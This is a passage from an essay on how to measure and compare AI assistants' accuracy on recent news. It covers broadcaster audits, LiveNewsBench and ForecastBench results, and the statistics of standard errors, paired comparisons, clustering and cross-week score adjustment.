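| Questions | General questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" | Small details from that day's BBC articles |
| Form of the answer | Free text | One of five options |
| What counts as a failure | A significant problem on any of five criteria | The wrong option |
| Products | Free consumer versions | Models with search, through programming interfaces |
| Date | May–June 2025 | February 2026 |

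The criteria explain a large part of the gap. Counting only significant problems with accuracy brings the audit's 45% down to 20%.

The 95% figure also covers only the two best assistants. All six averaged 88%, an error rate of 12%. When the researchers removed the answer options in April, about 29% of the answers were wrong. The automated test therefore had a higher error rate than the audit when both used free-text answers and only accuracy was counted.

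That doesn't mean the assistants became less accurate between 2025 and 2026. Many of the audit's questions, such as whether Türkiye is in the EU, were much easier to answer than the automated ones. The audit's 20% also leaves out smaller inaccuracies, which raters could mark as "some issues".

No study has changed these differences one at a time, so nobody has measured how much each contributes. A useful experiment would put the broadcasters' questions and the automated ones to the same assistants on the same day, and have journalists rate both sets of replies. Until someone does this, the gap between the two studies' rates is meaningless, and the rates don't show a trend over time either.

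### Who runs the audits

Public broadcasters and NewsGuard have a stake in the results. In the same publication as their findings, the EBU and BBC ask for more control over how AI companies use their content and complain that AI answers may be taking readers away from publishers. The EBU is also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sources, so it benefits if people believe chatbots can't judge sources on their own.

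These interests are a reason to check the ratings, but they don't show the ratings are wrong. Some findings go against these interests. The BBC reported a marked improvement, and NPR and NewsGuard found chatbots better than search engines at challenging propaganda. I expect any bias is more likely to affect what raters count as an error than to make them invent one.

One example is ChatGPT's account of Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had reopened it while the appeal was under way. The BBC's journalist called this materially unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint, though many readers would think the error minor.

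Outsiders could test for this by rating a sample of the same replies without knowing which assistant wrote them or which broadcaster asked the questions. If they found far fewer significant issues, the broadcasters' standards would explain part of the 45%. AI companies have interests too, so they are no better placed than the broadcasters to do this rating.

### Whether the questions represent what people ask

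Google's complaint that the propaganda questions are rare applies in some degree to every audit. An assistant's overall error rate is the sum, over all types of question, of

share of questions of that type × error rate on that type

If one news question in 1,000 rests on foreign propaganda and assistants fail a quarter of those, the failures would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall error rate. Google is therefore right that the test is weak evidence about typical use, but a person who asks such a question still has a one-in-four chance of a bad answer.

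NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading questions on the grounds that some people come to chatbots with false assumptions and others use them to produce propaganda. This justifies including such questions, but it doesn't show how common they are, which an auditor would need to know to turn the results into an overall rate.

AI companies are in a better position to measure how often people ask about each kind of news, because they can study their own users' conversations. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Similar figures for questions about deadlines, disasters or wars would let auditors weight their results by how common each topic is. The companies could publish these figures without releasing anyone's conversations.

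Some auditors choose difficult questions on purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested six models with 400 prompts each about voting in ten American states. It picked the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or faced lawsuits that might change them. Outdated answers are most likely in such states, so testing there is an efficient way to find errors, but the error rate for those ten states would probably be higher than the rate for the whole country.

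The EBU and BBC started from real audience questions, which is better, but they still chose 30 of them and rated only replies to single questions. Many users also ask follow-up questions, which may lead an assistant to correct its first answer or add new mistakes. Auditors would have to rate whole conversations to find out which happens.

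## Comparing systems fairly

A ranking can be wrong even if the testers wrote good questions and graded every answer correctly. The top system may have had a better search tool, been tested on an easier week of news, or been luckier.

### Equal conditions

Testers should put each question to every system at the same time, as Suzgun and colleagues did in the BBC study. Otherwise, a system asked later may find corrections published after the others searched.

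Search engines also adapt their results to location. Using only American servers, as that study did, treats the assistants alike but may lower all their Hindi scores. Testers should try to ask from the country where the users live as well, so that the comparison is representative as well as fair.

The systems should come from the same product tier, free or paid, and have similar settings, though this can be hard to arrange. On LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning and a limit of 16,384 output tokens (words or pieces of words), but ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and with a limit of 4,096. The results are for those two configurations, and Claude might have scored differently with reasoning on.

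Testers also need to record the exact name of the model and the date they tested it. Some names, such as "grok-4-0709", include a release date, but others, such as "gpt-5", do not.

### A shared search tool or each company's own

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same search program. It returned ten results per search, each with a short excerpt, and the standard setting allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. They also tried other search limits and tested two models with their makers' own search services. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 200 reviewed questions about November and December 2025:

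| Model | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches | Maker's own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 | not tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | not tested |

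With the shared tool and five searches, Claude was 8 points ahead of GPT-5.2. With the companies' own tools, it was 50 points behind.

Testing models with the shared search tool shows which one uses that tool best. A developer who can choose any model for a news assistant needs to know this. Testing them with the companies' own tools shows which combination of model and search gives more correct answers, which matters more to someone buying a finished service. Neither test exactly reproduces the companies' apps, which may add other instructions and search limits.

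Some models are better than others at operating the shared tool, which affects their scores. Kimi K2 Thinking got the format of its search or page requests wrong on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Those failed requests partly explain its low score, which might have been higher with a program that accepted its format. The scores with one search have a similar problem, because several models, including Kimi, often ignored the one-search limit and the program counted the attempt as a failure.

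Claude's 40% is also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues could only guess at the cause. Their suggestions included the instructions, the search engine and the number of searches. In the BBC test two months later, the same model scored 90.4% with Anthropic's search. Those questions were multiple choice and probably easier, but a gap of 50 points suggests that something about the LiveNewsBench setup suited Claude badly. The problem with GPT-5.2's 90% is that OpenAI's service may have run more than five searches per question.

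The search limit changed the ranking even with the shared tool. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 tied for first with a limit of one search, and DeepSeek led with limits of three or more. Claude was second with a limit of five and fourth with a limit of seven.

That last drop is odd because Claude averaged only 2.9 searches per question with a limit of five, so raising the limit to seven should have affected few questions. Yet it got 30 more questions wrong at the higher limit. That is too many to be chance, and the extra searches are an unlikely cause. If the two runs were on different days, a change in the search index or a connection fault might explain the drop. Testers should run each setting more than once and report both how many searches the systems were allowed and how many they used.

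### How much of a score is luck

A test uses a sample of all the questions the testers could have asked. Another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error, which measures this variation, next to every score. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

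where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. Claude's 82% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, which is about 5 points either way. If testers drew many such samples, the margin around the score would include the system's underlying accuracy about 95% of the time.

This margin applies to accuracy on the wider supply of questions, which a tester does not always want to know. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test from accuracy on the larger population they represent, and advises evaluators to state which they mean. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions. A learner only has to know those questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. In a news test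 it does, because people need an assistant that can answer more than last month's 200 questions.

The formula works badly on small tests. If a chatbot answers all 30 questions in an audit correctly, *p* is 1 and the formula gives a margin of zero, although 30 questions are too few to show that the chatbot never fails. A Wilson interval, which handles extreme scores better, runs from about 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and shows that the formula can also fail when the questions come in related groups.

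Even on larger tests, the published margins are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of Claude's score, the real margin would be 9 to 13 points. Messing's work is one of several recent studies of variation that the simple formula leaves out, such as differences caused by the wording of the prompt and the choice of grader.

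### Comparing systems on the same questions

If two systems answer different questions, the squared standard error of the difference between their scores is the sum of the squared standard errors of each score. If they score 82% and 74% on 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.027² + 0.031²) = 0.041. The 95% margin of error is then about 8 points, so the 8-point lead could barely be due to chance.

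If both systems answer the same questions, the testers can do better by comparing them question by question. This is called a paired comparison. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, do not separate them, so only the others count. Call the number that only the first system gets right *b* and the number that only the second gets right *c*. The difference in accuracy is *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and

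standard error of *d* = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*)

Two imaginary systems, P and Q, score 82% and 74% on the same 200 questions. Only P is right on 30 of the questions, and only Q on 14. The difference in accuracy, *d*, is 16/200 = 0.08, and its standard error is √((0.22 − 0.0064)/200) = 0.033. The 95% margin of error is 6.4 points, down from 8 when the two scores are treated as independent, so P's lead is clearly larger than chance would normally produce.

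Pairing helps more when the systems tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests in areas such as coding and mathematics. In many tests, the standard error of the difference was about the same as that of a single score. If this held for LiveNewsBench, a lead of about 5 points would be enough to distinguish two systems at Claude's level of accuracy. It may not hold for news questions, because assistants with different search engines can fail on different stories.

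By the same method, the BBC study is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first, is more accurate than Grok 4. Gemini 3 Flash got about 92 of the 2,100 questions wrong and Grok 4 about 105. For a lead of about a dozen questions to be statistically significant, there could be at most about 37 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong, so the two would have to share at least 80 errors. That seems unlikely for systems with different search tools. Suzgun and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can check.

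Comparing more systems also makes it more likely that some will differ significantly by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models with the shared tool, which makes 78 possible pairs. If all 13 were equally accurate, about four pairs would differ significantly by chance. Software can correct for the number of comparisons. For example, the free library *evalci* (2026) does this using the result for every question.

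### More answers or more questions

According to *evalci*, scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can average out this variation by asking each question several times.

Miller calculates the benefit of repeating questions for a simple case, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Asking each question *K* times multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Asking twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

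Twice as many new questions would halve the variance for the same number of answers, so new questions are better when they are easy to produce, as in OKBench. Repeats are more useful when reviewed questions are scarce, or when the tester wants to know how consistent an assistant is. Pairing makes repeats more useful, because much of the luck in choosing questions affects both systems equally. Wang estimates that telling a typical pair of models apart on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, takes a gap of 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

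With a live search engine, all the repeats should take place within a short time. Otherwise, later attempts may find newer reports.

### Questions about the same event or day

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. But results on questions from one article tend to go together, as with the repeated questions in Full Fact's audit, because an assistant that can't find the article may get them all wrong. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster. The same correction applies here: with *m* questions per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of a score grows by a factor of

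1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Even a weak correlation widens the margin of error noticeably if the clusters are large. With 25 questions per day and a ρ of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The standard error is therefore multiplied by √2.2, or about 1.5, so the margin of 5.3 points for a score of 82% on 200 questions becomes almost 8.

The effect can be much larger. Miller measured it with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 by the ordinary formula and 1.34 by the one that allows for clusters. On RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error that allows for clusters was only 10% higher than the ordinary one. Testers should therefore calculate the correction from their own results rather than guess it.

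OKBench resembles these reading tests because GPT-4.1 writes five questions about each article. If the correlation between questions on the same article were 0.3, the factor would again be 2.2, and OKBench's 2,350 questions would give about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

The BBC results allow a rough check on clustering by day. GPT-5's daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Chance alone would produce the same figure with 150 independent questions a day and 85% accuracy, since √(0.85 × 0.15/150) is 2.9 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard deviation was 2.8 points, and chance would produce 2.4. A correlation of 0.05 among results for each service's 25 daily questions would have raised the expected figures to about 4.3 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for Claude. The correlation was probably weaker, although 14 days are too few to estimate it precisely.

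Clustering does less harm in a paired comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) models each score as the sum of an overall average, terms for the system and the cluster (here, the day), and noise. If a day is equally hard for both systems, subtracting one score from the other removes the day's term. A problem remains only when some days favour one system. For example, a day on which the BBC had many exclusive stories might favour an assistant that can read the BBC's site. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that allows for this, and that version should be the default for news tests.

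### Comparing scores from different weeks

Scores from a rolling test are harder to compare than scores from a fixed one, because new systems answer new questions. Wang likens this to two students who take exams from different years, where the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier exam.

Suppose that system A takes the test in week one and system B in week two. The testers also run a reference system, which they keep unchanged, in both weeks:

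| | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | |
| System B | | 74% |
| Reference system | 78% | 68% |

System A, tested in week one, scored higher than system B, tested in week two. But the reference system scored 10 points lower in week two than in week one, which suggests that the week-two questions were harder. A beat the reference system by 2 points and B beat it by 6, so B is 4 points ahead of A relative to the reference system.

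This adjusted lead is less certain than one from a single week because it depends on four scores instead of two. If each week has 200 questions and each system's results correlate at 0.5 with the reference's, the margin of error is about 8 points. If A and B had answered the same 200 questions with the same correlation, it would have been about 6. The evidence that B is better is therefore weak. Running several reference systems would help, since their average is less noisy than a single system's score.

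With many systems and many questions, testers can make all these adjustments at once by fitting the model

score of system *i* on question *j* = skill of *i* + ease of *j* + error

A computer finds the skill and ease values that come closest to all the observed scores, even if most systems skipped most questions. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. In the example above, it would also put B 4 points ahead.

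ForecastBench uses this kind of model for its dataset questions. The scores are squared errors, so the question term measures difficulty and a lower skill term is better. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market gave an event a 60% chance, a system gave it 70% and it happened. The market's squared error is 0.16 and the system's is 0.09, so the system's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the system did better than the market.

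The fixed effects model needs some overlap between the systems' questions. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they can be compared only through other models that answered some questions from both sets. Each comparison in such a chain adds error. If each has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, a chain of four has a standard error of 2 points. This is one reason the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

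### When the reference changes

The adjustment assumes that the reference system is equally good in both weeks. A commercial assistant makes a poor reference, because its maker can change it without changing its name. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the parts that can change include the model's weights, the search index, the ranking of results and the safety filters. If an update made the reference 3 points better between the two weeks, the second week would look 3 points easier than it was, and the adjusted score of any system tested then would be 3 points too low.

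A downloaded model can't change in this way, but it does go out of date, so its scores may fall even if the questions are no harder. The adjustment then treats this decline as extra difficulty and gives newer systems credit for it. According to Dominus, ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. In a news test, a frozen model with live search also depends on a search engine that changes.

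Testers can guard against both problems by running at least two reference systems from different companies, including one downloaded model, and regularly replacing the oldest. If the references' scores suddenly move apart, one of the systems has probably changed. Testers should run each new reference alongside the old ones for a few rounds so that scores from before and after the switch can be compared.

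### When gaps depend on difficulty

The model also assumes that a better system is ahead by the same amount on easy and hard questions, which can't always be true. If the reference gets 97% in an easy week, no system can beat it by 6 points.

One alternative is to compare odds. At 74%, B has odds of 2.85 to 1 of answering correctly, and the reference has odds of 2.13 to 1 in the same week, so B's odds are 1.34 times as high. If that ratio also held in week one, B would have scored about 82.6% to A's 80%, a lead of 2.6 points instead of 4. In week two's conditions, the same method puts B ahead by 3.4 points. The data don't show which method is right, because only the reference took both tests.

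Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend considering models of this broader type. These models also estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. If enough systems answer the same questions, testers can check which model fits better. If not, they should report the adjusted results from both models and treat a lead that appears in only one as unproven.

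Dominus found that the assumption fails on ForecastBench. Across its market questions, when the market's squared error was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full error therefore overcorrects, and a typical forecaster gets a better adjusted score on questions where the market's error was high. If one set of questions had an average market error 0.03 higher than another, the advantage would be about 0.01, which is more than half of the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market price.

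In that case, the distortion was tiny. Strong forecasters' results varied much less with difficulty, and the superforecasters' questions were not especially favourable. Correcting for the mix of questions changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. But a new system that answered an unusual mix of questions could gain or lose more.

### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

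The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and the accuracy of those forecasts relative to the market had not changed.

Dominus traced the fall to the last step of the calculation. After subtracting each question's difficulty, ForecastBench adds back a constant, *C*, which is the average difficulty of all its market questions, and converts the result into an index:

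index = (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)) × 100

The superforecasters' raw Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. In April, *C* was about 0.056 and the index was (1 − √0.0388) × 100 = 80.3. By August, *C* had risen to 0.077 because the questions that had resolved by then were harder on average, and the same adjusted score gave an index of (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6.

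A change in *C* affects every system on the same day, so it does not alter the ranking, but it makes comparisons between dates misleading. In April, when Good Judgment quoted the superforecasters' score of 80.3, the nearest AI system had 75.8. In August, Cassi's system had 76.6. Comparing that with the superforecasters' April score would suggest that they were still almost 4 points ahead, but in the table for that same day in August they were 1 point behind.

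Gaps in the index can also change size when the forecasts stay the same. In April the superforecasters were 4.0 points above the line for the market price on the due date, and in August they were 3.3 points above it. This happens because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, so the same improvement in the Brier score adds more points when the score is already low. An improvement from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, but an improvement from 0.06 to 0.05 adds 2.1 points.

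The choice of scale can change a forecast about AI progress. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the same results and projected parity with superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, before either date.

ForecastBench could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the adjusted score next to the index, as Dominus recommends. A news test that adjusts its scores has the same problem if it adds back the average difficulty of all questions so far. Its testers should either keep that average constant or recalculate every old score whenever it changes, and date each table.

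### What to report

NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes its three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. For a comparison of assistants on recent news, the published results should include at least the following:

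- the exact model name, product tier and settings of every system, with the date, time and location of the requests
- which search tool each system used, how many searches it was allowed and how many it made
- the number of questions and of clusters, such as articles or days, with the standard error of each score
- the difference between each pair of systems on the same questions, with its margin
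- the numbers of wrong answers, refusals and technical failures, counted separately
- both raw and adjusted scores if the systems took the test in different weeks, along with the reference systems' scores
- the ranking under the same-day answer key and under the corrected one, with the date of each key.

If possible, testers should also release the result for every question, so that others can recalculate the margins, try a different adjustment or make a paired comparison, which an average alone does not allow. A Stanford catalogue has such results for 94 systems and 7,877 items from RealTime QA, the weekly quiz by Kasai and colleagues.

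The last item on the list matters because corrected answers can reverse a ranking, and they can also turn a clear lead into a doubtful one. Return to P and Q, which scored 82% and 74%, and suppose that news outlets correct four of the 200 answers over the next two weeks. Q had given the corrected answer to all four. P had given the first reported answer to three of them and a different wrong answer to the fourth. P therefore ends up with three fewer right answers and Q with four more:

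| | Same-day key | Key corrected after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| System P (standard error) | 82.0% (2.8) | 80.5% (2.8) |
| System Q (standard error) | 74.0% (3.1) | 76.0% (3.0) |
| P's lead | 8.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% range for the lead | 1.6 to 14.4 | −2.0 to 11.0 |

P is still first under the corrected key, but its lead is now small enough to be luck.
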